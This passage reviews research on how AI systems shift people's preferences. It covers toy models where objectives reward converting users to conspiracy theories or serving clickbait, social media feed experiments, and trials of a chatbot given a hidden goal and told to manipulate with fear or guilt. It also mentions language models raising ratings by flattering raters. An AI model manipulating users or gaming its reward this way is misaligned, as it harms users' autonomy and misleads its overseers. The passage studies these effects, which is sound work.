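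For Bob, the answer is again inaction. Each time the system shows conspiracy theories instead of doing nothing, original Bob's total falls by 110 points, so he vetoes any policy that shows them even once. Converted Bob would gain 200 points each time, but the criterion never adds the two together, so their points need not be worth the same.

Unambiguous desirability resembles a test from the ethics of nudging, the practice of steering people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that the nudge might have produced that approval, and proposed that the person should have to agree both before and after. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's test to long series of actions and to every mental state the person could reach.

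### The writer's curse

Carroll and colleagues adapted an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. If left alone, he never tries, and he keeps the ambition. An AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would hate living as one.

Initial reward scores everything by ambitious Derek's judgement, so the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. Natural-shifts reward leads to the same policy, because Derek would have stayed ambitious without the system. Once he has to write the poems, Derek scores his life at −10 per step, but the system's total doesn't include those scores. Either baseline therefore leads the system to give him preferences that he neither started with nor would have developed alone.

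This is surprising, because a system scored by fixed preferences seems to have nothing to gain by changing them. In one sense it doesn't, since it is rewarded for the poetry and would earn just as much if Derek became a poet and loved it. The change in Derek is a side effect. By Everitt and colleagues' narrower definition, the system has no incentive to control his preferences, but by the broader definition it has an incentive to influence them, because every optimal policy changes them. Farquhar and colleagues' stability requirement was meant to exclude such cases, and Derek's preferences are not stable, since ordinary help with his ambition is enough to overturn them.

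Used as a constraint, the same no-AI baseline rules out any policy that turns Derek against poetry, because he would have stayed ambitious without the system. The system therefore leaves him alone. Unambiguous desirability also requires inaction here, because unhappy Derek would veto the poetry.

It is less clear that the system wronged Derek than that it wronged Bob. People do choose vocations they expect to make them miserable, and ambitious Derek cared more about poetry than about happiness. But by the time he is a poet, he no longer has the ambition that made the misery worthwhile.

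In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, a shortfall he scores at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the only way to get him to drink two is to make him aim for three. The system can do this by making him anxious about dehydration. The result scores a perfect 0 by his original standard but −5 by his new one, because he is worried and still misses his target.

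Clickbait causes a similar problem. Users who still trust their recommendations enjoy it more than news, and they become disillusioned only after the system has served it. If every step is scored as a user who still trusts the system would judge it, the disillusionment never lowers the score, and the highest-scoring policy is to serve clickbait indefinitely.

### Which objectives choose inaction

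Carroll and colleagues worked out optimal policies for five toy examples. The fifth is a personal trainer app that can nudge a tired user to exercise. The table shows what the system does under seven of their eight objectives when each person starts in their original state. Final reward scores everything by the person's judgement at the end, and myopic reward counts only the next step. The table omits the eighth objective, privileged reward, because its results depend on which reward function the designer believes to be correct. In the clickbait example, serving news counts as doing nothing.

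| Objective | Conspiracies | Poetry | Clickbait | Exercise | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts Bob | Nothing | News, then clickbait at the last step | Nudges | Nothing |
| Final | Converts Bob | Encourages until the last step | News | Nudges | Nothing |
| Initial | Nothing | Encourages | Clickbait | Nothing | Raises target to 3 |
| Natural shifts | Nothing | Encourages | Clickbait | Nothing | Raises target to 3 |
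| Constrained real-time | Nothing | Nothing | News | Nothing | Nothing |
| Myopic | Nothing | Encourages | Clickbait | Nothing | Raises target to 4 |
| ParetoUD | Nothing | Nothing | News | Nothing | Raises target to 3 |

The constrained objective leads to inaction in all five examples, and ParetoUD does in four. Each of the other objectives leads to inaction from start to finish in only two. Where several policies tied for best, Carroll and colleagues listed the one that looked worst.

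The rows for initial and natural-shifts reward are identical because nobody in these examples would change if the system left them alone, so the examples can't show how a starting-preference baseline differs from a no-AI baseline. The two baselines would give different results for someone like Ines, who would have turned to politics without the app.

Final reward gives a system the most freedom to change people. Even over a single step, the best policy is to convert Bob, because his preferences after conversion determine the score. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this objective, since people rate an answer after reading it. A model can raise its score by flattering the raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

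ParetoUD lets the system frighten Charlie about dehydration. Whatever his target, every version of him would rather drink two units than one, so none of them uses the veto. Under this criterion, each version compares the two outcomes with its own level of worry held fixed, so the worry cancels out. If the harm is being in the new state of mind, the veto doesn't protect him from it.

### The same numbers in a different story

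In the exercise example, the tired user, Diana, is slumped on the sofa scrolling through her phone. A nudge from the app would get her exercising and leave her energised. When tired, she gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. When energised, she gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, even for times when she is tired.

These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions change Diana's state of mind in the same way as his. Yet many people who side with original Bob over converted Bob will side with energised Diana over tired Diana, although Diana becomes energised only through the system's influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not determine whose judgement should count. If it is right to leave Bob alone and right to nudge Diana, any general rule that uses only rewards and transition probabilities must get one of them wrong.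 A designer can choose a suitable rule by hand for a toy example, but a social media company needs one rule that works for hobbies, holidays and political parties.

Carroll and colleagues are not certain that Diana's case is the reverse of Bob's. When they rated the policies, they called leaving her alone more or less acceptable and nudging her hard to assess, since doing so against her wishes may be paternalistic. But one convincing pair of stories is enough for the argument, and Diana's is easy to strengthen by supposing that she installed the app last week because she knew she would feel like this.

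One could reply, as that addition suggests, that the model leaves out the facts that separate the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on such gaps, but doubt that designers could ever elicit everything relevant. One gap is built into the model, because its reward functions score what the system does and not the change from one state of mind to another. Diana therefore can't directly express a wish to become more energetic, and Bob can't directly express a wish to avoid becoming a conspiracy theorist. Ashton and Franklin thought a recommender must learn such meta-preferences.

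Measured against the no-AI baseline, the system influenced the person in both stories. That measurement is correct, but it does not show which person has grounds for complaint. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that a system serving people's current preferences risks shifting them, and that avoiding this requires a way to tell legitimate changes of values from illegitimate ones.

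### Systems that can't do nothing

All these comparisons assume that one of the system's actions counts as doing nothing. A feed has no obvious action of this kind, so Carroll and colleagues had to pick one for the clickbait example. They chose serving news because they expected a recommender based on users' upvotes to do that by default, and they admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

The results depend on which action counts as doing nothing. Suppose clickbait had been chosen instead, because last year's recommender served it. The two most cautious objectives would then both keep the clickbait. The constrained objective would require the system to disillusion users, because they would become disillusioned by default. Unambiguous desirability would rule out switching to news, because a user who still trusts the recommendations prefers clickbait and would veto the change.

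Carroll and colleagues reply that the assumption is still useful for analysing systems in theory. They add that designers should be more careful about influence in settings where it is especially hard to say what inaction would mean. This is a reasonable defence of the definition as a tool for thinking, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to train a system with the constrained objective. Training requires one specific default, and the system will be only as harmless as that default.

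### Does unambiguous desirability allow anything?

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Their claim that inaction always meets the criterion is not quite right. Inaction always passes the veto test, since it is as good as itself, but it can fail the test of Pareto efficiency. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher and whom the system can persuade to do either. The Taylor who becomes a cook prefers cooking and the one who becomes a teacher prefers teaching, but both agree with undecided Taylor that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage either career but not to do nothing.

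Kanwal and Tran's prediction is still plausible, and Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction may be the only acceptable policy in many domains. One reason is that the person gets a veto in every mental state they could reach under *some* policy, including states that only manipulation could produce. A system with more ways of changing people therefore faces more vetoes. If a tutoring program could persuade Ines to despise statistics, that version of her could veto ordinary statistics lessons, even if the program would never do so.

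Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, the designers may need to reconsider building the system at all. That is a fair response for a feed that nobody needs, but much less convincing for addiction treatment, because a patient's judgement while addicted might be enough to rule out the treatment. Kanwal and Tran argue that a no-intervention baseline suits attempts to limit manipulation, but is not enough if the person's preferences already reflect harm such as addiction or discrimination.

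### Later versions of the model

Kanwal and Tran (2026) extend the dynamic-reward model by separating beliefs from preferences. In their version, an action can change the state of the world *x*, the person's preferences θ and the person's beliefs *b*, and so can *m*, the way in which the system presents information and options:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

One proposal caps divergence from a reference policy and also requires that the expected factual error not increase in any belief that shapes the person's preferences.

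This condition could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. If the conspiracy theories are false, converting Bob makes his beliefs less accurate, whereas a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana about anything, so the two cases would no longer have the same mathematics. But the condition covers only factual mistakes, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where the evidence is limited. It also would not help with Derek, who could come to hate poetry without being wrong about any facts.

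*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that an AI system could shift a society's preferences by changing enough individuals' minds or by affecting who belongs to the society. In the second case, the society's preferences could depart from the no-AI baseline even if no member's preferences changed. The paper also notes that the dynamic-reward model resembles a reward machine, an existing way of describing tasks whose rewards depend on what has happened so far.

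*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who relies more and more on an AI adviser. As in the 2024 model, the point of comparison is what happens without the system, but what the adviser changes is the course of events instead of the person's reward function:

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) · T₀(· | xₜ) + εₜ · D(· | xₜ, mₜ)

T₀ describes what tends to happen next when the person acts alone, D describes what happens when the advice *m* decides, and ε is the adviser's share of control over what happens. This share can grow with use, so an adviser can use its current influence to gain more later. In the paper's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions, finds that they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later she can't work out the route alone, although her goals have never changed.

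If her judgement of outcomes is also the same as it would have been, then under the 2024 definition the assistant has not influenced her, even though it now decides every turn. The advice-channel model detects her dependence, but it cannot represent a driver who uses advice to think for herself, for example by guessing from an unexpected turn that there is traffic ahead and choosing a different way round it.

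## Switching the ranking algorithm off: experiments on social media feeds

A designer can include "do nothing" as a policy in a formal model, but researchers working with real users have to replace the ranking algorithm with something, and any replacement also determines what people see. Most experiments on social media use a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Others pay people to leave the platform for a few weeks. No experiment has gotten everyone to leave, but surveys and simulations give some idea of what would happen.

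For Ines, "without the algorithm" could mean getting videos from the channels she follows in the order they came out. It could also mean that she deletes the app while her sister and friends keep it, or that none of them ever had it. Her politics in June might differ in each case.

The experiments mostly measured political attitudes, such as which policies people think the government should put first. These attitudes are preferences in the broad sense that Franklin and colleagues use, but the experiments also measured knowledge and beliefs.

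### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* The study was part of a joint project between outside academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group of consenting US adults had chronological feeds while the control group kept the ranked feed. The treatment was therefore the removal of an AI system, whereas in a trial that gives people a chatbot, the treatment is access to one.

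*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises how the chronological feed changed what people saw. On Facebook, politically like-minded sources supplied 48.1 per cent of content, compared with 53.7 per cent in the ranked feed. The share from sources on the other side also fell, from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent. Uncivil content dropped by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. People also spent less time on the platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube, which have their own ranking algorithms.

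But the two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, participation, issue polarisation or affective polarisation, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Iyer notes, among other explanations, that three months may be too short and that participants' friends still had ranked feeds. So the algorithm could still affect a participant through what her friends saw and posted.

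### A comparison group that changed during the trial

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking while the experiment was running. Meta designed them to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues did not report the changes, although they acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results.

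Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by around 24 per cent after the election. In the experiment, the untrustworthy share of content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. As a rough check, if the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent throughout the trial, the gap without them would have been about 22 per cent, or roughly half as large.

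That calculation probably overcorrects, since 40 of the trial's 91 days came before election day. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. On the other hand, a surge in false election claims could have hidden some of the effect of the changes.

The experiment still shows how a chronological feed compared with the feed Facebook ran that autumn, but it is much weaker evidence about Facebook's ordinary ranking. Nobody has shown that the ordinary version was more divisive than the emergency one, but if it was, the trial could have missed the difference.

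*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), a study from the same project, states that Meta could not block publication of any results. This protected the findings, but Meta still ran the algorithm, so it could have changed the control condition. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, but platforms do not register changes to their ranking. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could change its algorithm during a study to make itself look better.

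### Switching the algorithm on and off at X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without the platform's cooperation. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a chronological "Following" feed and a ranked "For you" feed, which also included posts from accounts they did not follow. The polling company YouGov recruited active US users, and the researchers paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the final survey, about a quarter had used the chronological feed before the experiment and the rest had used the ranked one.

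This let the researchers run two experiments. They compared people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked feed with people who stayed on the chronological feed. They also compared people who switched the other way with people who stayed on the ranked feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely participants' answers varied.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
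|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| View that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

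Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. The effects were modest. For example, among people who started with the chronological feed, about 41 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed expressed negative views of Ukraine's president, compared with 33 per cent of those who stayed. Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the shift.

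The switching-off comparison found no significant effect, but it was large enough to clearly detect a reversal of 0.12 standard deviations in all attitudes combined. It had 3,759 participants, about three times as many as the other comparison, and its p-value for that combined measure implies a margin of error of less than 0.05 standard deviations either way.

Gauthier and colleagues found part of the explanation in the accounts people followed. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some began to follow them. The researchers also recorded what people would see on the chronological tab. Among those who had started there, time on the ranked feed increased the number of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed by 60 per cent. Someone who returns to "Following" after seven weeks of "For you" therefore does not get her old feed back. The 60 per cent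 estimate is based on the minority of participants who installed a browser extension, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

The new follows may not be the whole explanation, because people can stay persuaded without further reminders. The two sets of participants also differed from the start. The ranked feed was the default, so people using the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and they were slightly older and more likely to have a degree. The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained after the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

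### Why removal and introduction answer different questions

Let Y(a, b) be people's average opinion after an earlier period with feed *a* and a later period with feed *b*, where each feed is either ranked (R) or chronological (C).

- Effect of switching on: Y(C, R) − Y(C, C)
- Effect of switching off: Y(R, C) − Y(R, R)
- Effect of having the ranked feed all along: Y(R, R) − Y(C, C)

People who ask what an algorithm has done to its users usually want to know the effect of having it all along, which equals

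[Y(R, R) − Y(R, C)] + [Y(R, C) − Y(C, C)]

A removal trial measures the effect in the left-hand brackets, which disappears when the ranked feed is removed. The right-hand brackets contain any effect that remains. A trial in which everybody began with the ranked feed cannot measure this remainder, because no participant spent the earlier period without that feed.

We can't tell from the Facebook and Instagram experiment whether years of ranked feeds had shaped its participants' politics before September 2020. If the algorithm had moved people to the right and they stayed there after it was gone, removing it would have no effect, just as if it had never moved anyone.

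A removal trial in effect uses a stepwise baseline, since it starts from preferences the system has already shaped. Researchers who begin studying people only after a lasting change, such as Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories, will not detect that change.

Removal trials are still useful for some decisions. A regulator deciding whether to make platforms switch existing users to chronological feeds needs to know how the switch would affect those users now, whatever happened to them earlier. But the regulator needs evidence about the effects of introducing an algorithm to decide whether to allow a new one, or whether an old one is to blame for the state of public opinion.

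Some of the people who switched the algorithm on in the X experiment had probably used it before, because the ranked feed was the default. An experiment that Twitter ran offers a cleaner comparison. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) reports that the company had randomly assigned 1 per cent of accounts to a control group and 4 per cent to a treatment group since June 2016. New accounts entered the experiment at creation, and each account kept its assignment for life.

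The control group had the chronological feed, so a control user who joined in 2018 chose which accounts to follow without a ranked feed of her own. This is as close as any of these studies comes to Y(C, C). Members of the treatment group could temporarily switch the algorithm off and still count as treated. Huszár and colleagues used the experiment to study how far political content spread, not how it affected people's opinions.

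### How neutral is a chronological feed?

Studies of *algorithmic amplification* measure how much more of some kind of content a ranked feed shows than a baseline feed would. Carroll and colleagues (2024) treat this as research on influence that, like their own definition, needs a supposedly neutral baseline. They note that researchers most often choose the chronological feed, though some use another recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all.

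The chronological feed is easy to describe, many platforms already offer it, and it doesn't involve predicting what a user will click. But it has its own biases, most obviously towards accounts that post often. If Ines follows only her sister, who posts once a day, and a political campaign that posts 30 times a day, the campaign supplies 30 of every 31 posts in her feed. The feed also favours whoever posted just before she opened the app.

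Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, make this bias explicit in a model of Italian Twitter between 2018 and 2022. An account's visibility grows as its number of posts raised to a power, γ. A chronological feed has γ = 1, so doubling the number of posts doubles the visibility. The researchers estimated values below 1 for the feeds that Twitter users actually had, which means that each extra post added less visibility than the one before. If γ were 0.5 and nothing else affected the order, the campaign's share of Ines's feed would fall from 97 to 85 per cent.

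This affects how to read claims about amplification. In the X experiment, news organisations supplied 26.7 per cent of posts in chronological feeds but only 11.3 per cent in ranked feeds. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the algorithm demotes news, which is true relative to the chronological feed. But news organisations tend to post often, so the chronological feed may have given them an unusually large share. The demotion might well look smaller against a baseline that gave each followed account equal space.

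The other bias comes from the list of followed accounts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared tweets from Twitter's engagement-based feed with tweets from a chronological one. After reading the tweets from the engagement-based feed, users tended to feel better about their own political side and worse about the other. The paper concludes that the algorithm selects more polarising content than one would expect from users' choice of accounts alone.

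That wording implies that users choose whom to follow independently of the algorithm. The X experiment shows that the algorithm partly shapes those choices, at least where the ranked feed recommends accounts that users don't yet follow. A long-time user's chronological feed contains posts from people she found through the algorithm, so comparing it with her ranked feed misses any influence the algorithm has had on both. If the algorithm leads Ines to follow 20 outraged commentators and then shows her their posts, both feeds will be full of outrage and the measured amplification may be close to zero.

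The baseline also becomes less independent of the algorithm over time. When a platform first introduces ranking, its chronological feed reflects whom people chose to follow without it. Five years later, that feed may consist largely of accounts people follow because the algorithm showed them. A random feed doesn't depend on the user's follows, but it has the problems of an untargeted recommender.

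### Leaving while everyone else stays

Paying people to leave a platform cuts them off from its ranking algorithm, but also from everything else on it, including the accounts they follow, messages from relatives and notices about local events. If their preferences change after they leave, any of these losses could be the cause.

Allcott and colleagues ran the largest trials of this kind, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who each spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent of these users $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The control group received $25 for staying away for only the first week. Giving both groups time off made their experiences more alike, which reduced the risk that they would drop out at different rates or guess what answers the researchers wanted. The trials therefore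 measured the effect of five further weeks away, rather than the effect of leaving compared with carrying on as usual.

Most people kept to the agreement. During those five weeks, about 15 to 20 per cent of the deactivation group used the platform on a typical day, compared with roughly 90 per cent of the control group.

People who left Facebook were still exposed to ranking algorithms. They spent about 2 more minutes a day on Instagram, 8 more on other social apps such as YouTube and Twitter, and 1 more on news apps, which together replaced about a quarter of the 43 minutes a day that the control group spent on Facebook's mobile app. The rest went to other apps and to activities that the researchers did not observe. Having people leave one feed therefore gives an estimate of life without that feed while several others are still available.

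People who left Facebook also reported getting less political information from television, online news and even the radio, where Ines would have picked up her politics without the app. The trial suggests that people who leave a feed may not make up for the lost political information elsewhere, although these figures are self-reported.

Leaving Facebook reduced political participation by 0.17 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.09, mainly because people signed fewer petitions and posted less about politics online. People who left Facebook also became worse at recognising recent news events. The effects on polarisation, turnout and trust in the election were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have reduced support for Trump slightly, but the estimate fell just short of the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

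Gauthier and colleagues suggest that leaving a platform can have political effects even when switching off its algorithm does not, because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they have come to follow. An earlier trial fits this explanation. When people left Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections, their polarisation on issues fell by 0.10 standard deviations. The 2020 trial fits it less well, since it ruled out a change even half that size. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because people were surrounded by politics during a presidential campaign with or without Facebook, or because of the choice of issues. If they are right about the campaign, the no-platform baseline depends on the year.

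Deactivating the apps also had a lasting effect on habits. After the payments ended, people who had deactivated Facebook spent 23 per cent less time on it than the control group, and those who had deactivated Instagram spent 15 per cent less. Their later behaviour was therefore not a return to normal.

### When everyone leaves

If Ines alone deletes the app, she misses the jokes her friends share from it and the plans they make on it, so she loses out partly because they still use it. Economists call it a spillover when one person's use of a product affects someone else. Taking spillovers into account can reverse a conclusion about whether the product makes people better off.

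In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured how much college students valued TikTok and Instagram, using choices that had real financial consequences. The standard measure of a free app's value is how much someone would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. By that measure, both platforms had a positive value, but it became negative after the researchers accounted for the harm to people who don't use them. Some active users would rather the platform did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues explained in a 2023 working paper that staying off social media can lead to social exclusion.

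Both answers can be true of the same person, as an invented example shows. Let V be how well off Ines is in dollars, where V is zero if nobody has the app.

- Nobody has the app: V = 0
- Everyone has it, including Ines: V = −20
- Everyone except Ines has it: V = −70

Leaving the app by herself would cost her $50, so she keeps her account. But she would pay $20 for the app never to have existed. Together, these amounts mean that other people's use of the app does her $70 of harm when she is not on it. A company could point to the $50 as proof that she benefits, but she benefits only compared with a world in which she alone is missing out.

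These are measures of value, not of changes in Ines's preferences, but the distinction between individual and collective baselines applies to influence too. Suppose her sister joined the campaign because of videos she saw on the app, and then talked Ines into politics over dinner. By the individual no-AI baseline, the app made no difference to Ines, because her sister would have persuaded her even if Ines alone had never had it. By the collective baseline, in which nobody had the app, her sister would not have joined the campaign and Ines might still be watching cooking videos. An experiment that randomly assigns individuals would miss this effect, because the sister's influence would be present in both groups and cancel out when they were compared.

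Spillovers also pass through the people who make the content. Munger, a political scientist, argues that by far the largest effect of social media is the feedback that audiences give to producers. If outrage gets more clicks, people who want clicks will produce more of it. Giving some users a chronological feed does not reverse this, because they still see posts written to compete for attention in everyone else's ranked feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes the same criticism of the Facebook and Instagram experiment. Twitter's control group has the same limitation, since nearly everyone in its members' networks was outside it.

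Pisani and colleagues used their model to estimate what would happen if a whole population got chronological feeds. The model covers users who retweeted Italian politicians and news outlets, and simulates their retweets each month under different feeds. The researchers measured segregation by how far the politicians and outlets fell into groups that shared audiences within the group but not across groups. Segregation fell in every simulation in which all users had chronological feeds, and in 86 per cent of simulations in which only a randomly chosen 10 per cent had them.

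A trial of individual attitudes could not have detected this, because segregation is a property of the whole network. But a change in segregation is not a change in preferences, since people could divide their retweets among more politicians without changing their opinions. The model also tracks real changes in segregation only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61 between its monthly averages and the actual figures.

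The simulated chronological feed has some of the same problems as a real one. The model counts a user as following an account if she retweeted it in the previous month, when she may well have had a ranked feed. Each simulated month starts from what users really did the month before, so the effects of the new feed never build up. Politicians and news outlets also post as often as they did in reality. So even though everyone has a chronological feed, the simulation only shows Italian Twitter one month after the ranking algorithm is removed, before the people who post there have responded to the change.

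## What the control group receives: trials of chatbot manipulation

Unlike the social media experiments, most chatbot trials give people a conversation they would not otherwise have had. The researchers must then decide what the control group does during that time. Its members could read a leaflet, argue with a person, chat with the same AI about something harmless, or do nothing, and the chatbot's measured effect depends on that choice.

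Suppose a chatbot persuades Ines to move her savings into a riskier fund. If a brochure would also have persuaded her, the chatbot had no effect compared with the brochure but a large effect compared with leaving her alone.

### Cards that take sides

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave the control group something close to the brochure. They work at Google DeepMind and tested its model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting the facts.

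Each participant considered a subject in public policy, finance or health. In public policy, they considered a proposal from their own country, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they compared two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but can leave people groggy and a slower one with few side effects. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject and rated their view again. The researchers then offered them ways to act on their view, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

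Two of the three groups learned more by talking to Gemini for at least five exchanges. In both, Gemini had a hidden goal of moving the participant towards one option. For one group, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other, they left out that instruction and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

The control group turned over six cards, which were also slanted. In finance, three cards praised the fund that the researchers had picked for that participant, and three criticised the other fund. In health, the cards looked like reviews from a focus group, with three in favour of one supplement and three against its rival.

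Akbulut and colleagues call the six one-sided cards a "non-AI baseline", but the cards are closer to a default policy, because they represent persuasion that someone might have used anyway. They differ from the no-AI baseline of the earlier sections because few people would read six such cards if there were no chatbot.

### How the odds ratios work

The researchers counted two kinds of belief change. Participants who began on the opposite side from the hidden goal "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. Those who began neutral or on the same side "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, such as from 60 to 80 when the scale ended at 100.

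The paper reports these changes as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. The counts for strengthened beliefs in finance are below.

- Chatbot told to manipulate: 316 strengthened, 328 did not, so the odds are 316/328 = 0.963
- Cards: 99 strengthened, 489 did not, so the odds are 99/489 = 0.202
- Odds ratio: 0.963/0.202 = 4.76

Strengthening happened to 49 per cent of the chatbot group and 17 per cent of the card group, so it was about 2.9 times as common with the chatbot. The odds ratio, for which 1 would mean that the chatbot and the cards did equally well, is higher, at 4.76. Odds ratios exaggerate differences in frequency when an outcome is fairly common, so the percentages are useful too.

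### Results in policy, finance and health

The table combines results from the three countries, although these differed, India's most of all. It shows the percentage of eligible participants who changed, followed in brackets by the odds ratio relative to the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot not told to manipulate | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47 | 55 (1.39) | 56 (1.46) |
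| Policy, flipped | 31 | 46 (1.83) | 49 (2.10) |
| Finance, strengthened | 17 | 42 (3.53) | 49 (4.76) |
| Finance, flipped | 35 | 62 (3.05) | 65 (3.44) |
| Health, strengthened | 58 | 50 (0.73) | 59 (1.04) |
| Health, flipped | 46 | 41 (0.79) | 55 (1.42) |

Both chatbots clearly outperformed the cards in policy and finance, but their effects on behaviour were smaller. After talking to either chatbot, people were more likely to sign a policy petition or stake their bonus on their investment strategy, but not significantly more likely to donate to a campaign or ask for a financial adviser. In health, neither chatbot had a significant effect on what people did.

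In the health rows, oddly, the chatbot that had a goal but no manipulative tactics strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did, and the difference was statistically significant. Half of the eligible participants still moved strongly in the direction of its goal, so the result doesn't mean that the chatbot put people off the supplement or protected them from influence. Nobody knows how many would have moved that far anyway, because the trial had no group that read nothing.

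Akbulut and colleagues point out that the health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because people found the user reviews on them more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Participants also found the chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

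In Google's announcement of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) reported that the AI was least effective on health, but did not mention the stronger cards. The odds ratios support that ranking, but they compare the chatbot with these particular cards, and better-written finance cards could have changed the order. In raw percentages, the chatbot told to manipulate strengthened the beliefs of 59 per cent of people in health and only 49 per cent in finance, although finance was still ahead for flips. The raw percentages are not a safe way to rank the subjects either, since it may be easier to become surer about a sleeping tablet than to move more money into a fund.

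Researchers can also use one chatbot as the baseline for the other, which shows what the instruction to manipulate added to a chatbot that already had a goal. In the policy conversations, the chatbot told to use manipulative tactics did so in 30.3 per cent of its replies, compared with 8.8 per cent for the other, but their effects did not differ significantly on any policy outcome. In finance, the manipulative chatbot strengthened more beliefs, and in health it did better on both belief measures.

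So in policy, ordinary persuasion probably explains most of the manipulative chatbot's effect beyond that of the cards. Comparing the chatbot with the cards can't separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call this outcome "persuasive efficacy" and not manipulative efficacy.

### Added effect and total effect

Let C be people's average view after talking to the chatbot, S their average view after reading slanted text, and N their average view after nothing persuasive. Then

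C − N = (C − S) + (S − N)

The left-hand side is the chatbot's total effect. A trial with slanted cards measures only C − S, the effect the chatbot adds beyond that of the cards. If the chatbot and the cards both changed everybody's mind, the trial would show no difference between them.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared persuasive AI conversations with two baselines. UK adults discussed political issues with AI models that tried to persuade them. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.51 points on a 100-point scale relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation, but by 3.60 points relative to a group that read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. The message alone therefore accounted for about 6.9 points, and a trial that used it as the only control would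 have reported about a third of the effect.

That proportion can't be applied to Gemini and its cards, because it depends on how good the text is. The added effect also reflects more than conversation, because a chatbot can supply far more information than six cards. In the 2025 experiments, the AI tended to be more persuasive when it made more factual claims. Akbulut and colleagues cite a similar finding from Lin and colleagues (2025), whose chatbots persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. A longer leaflet might therefore reduce the added effect.

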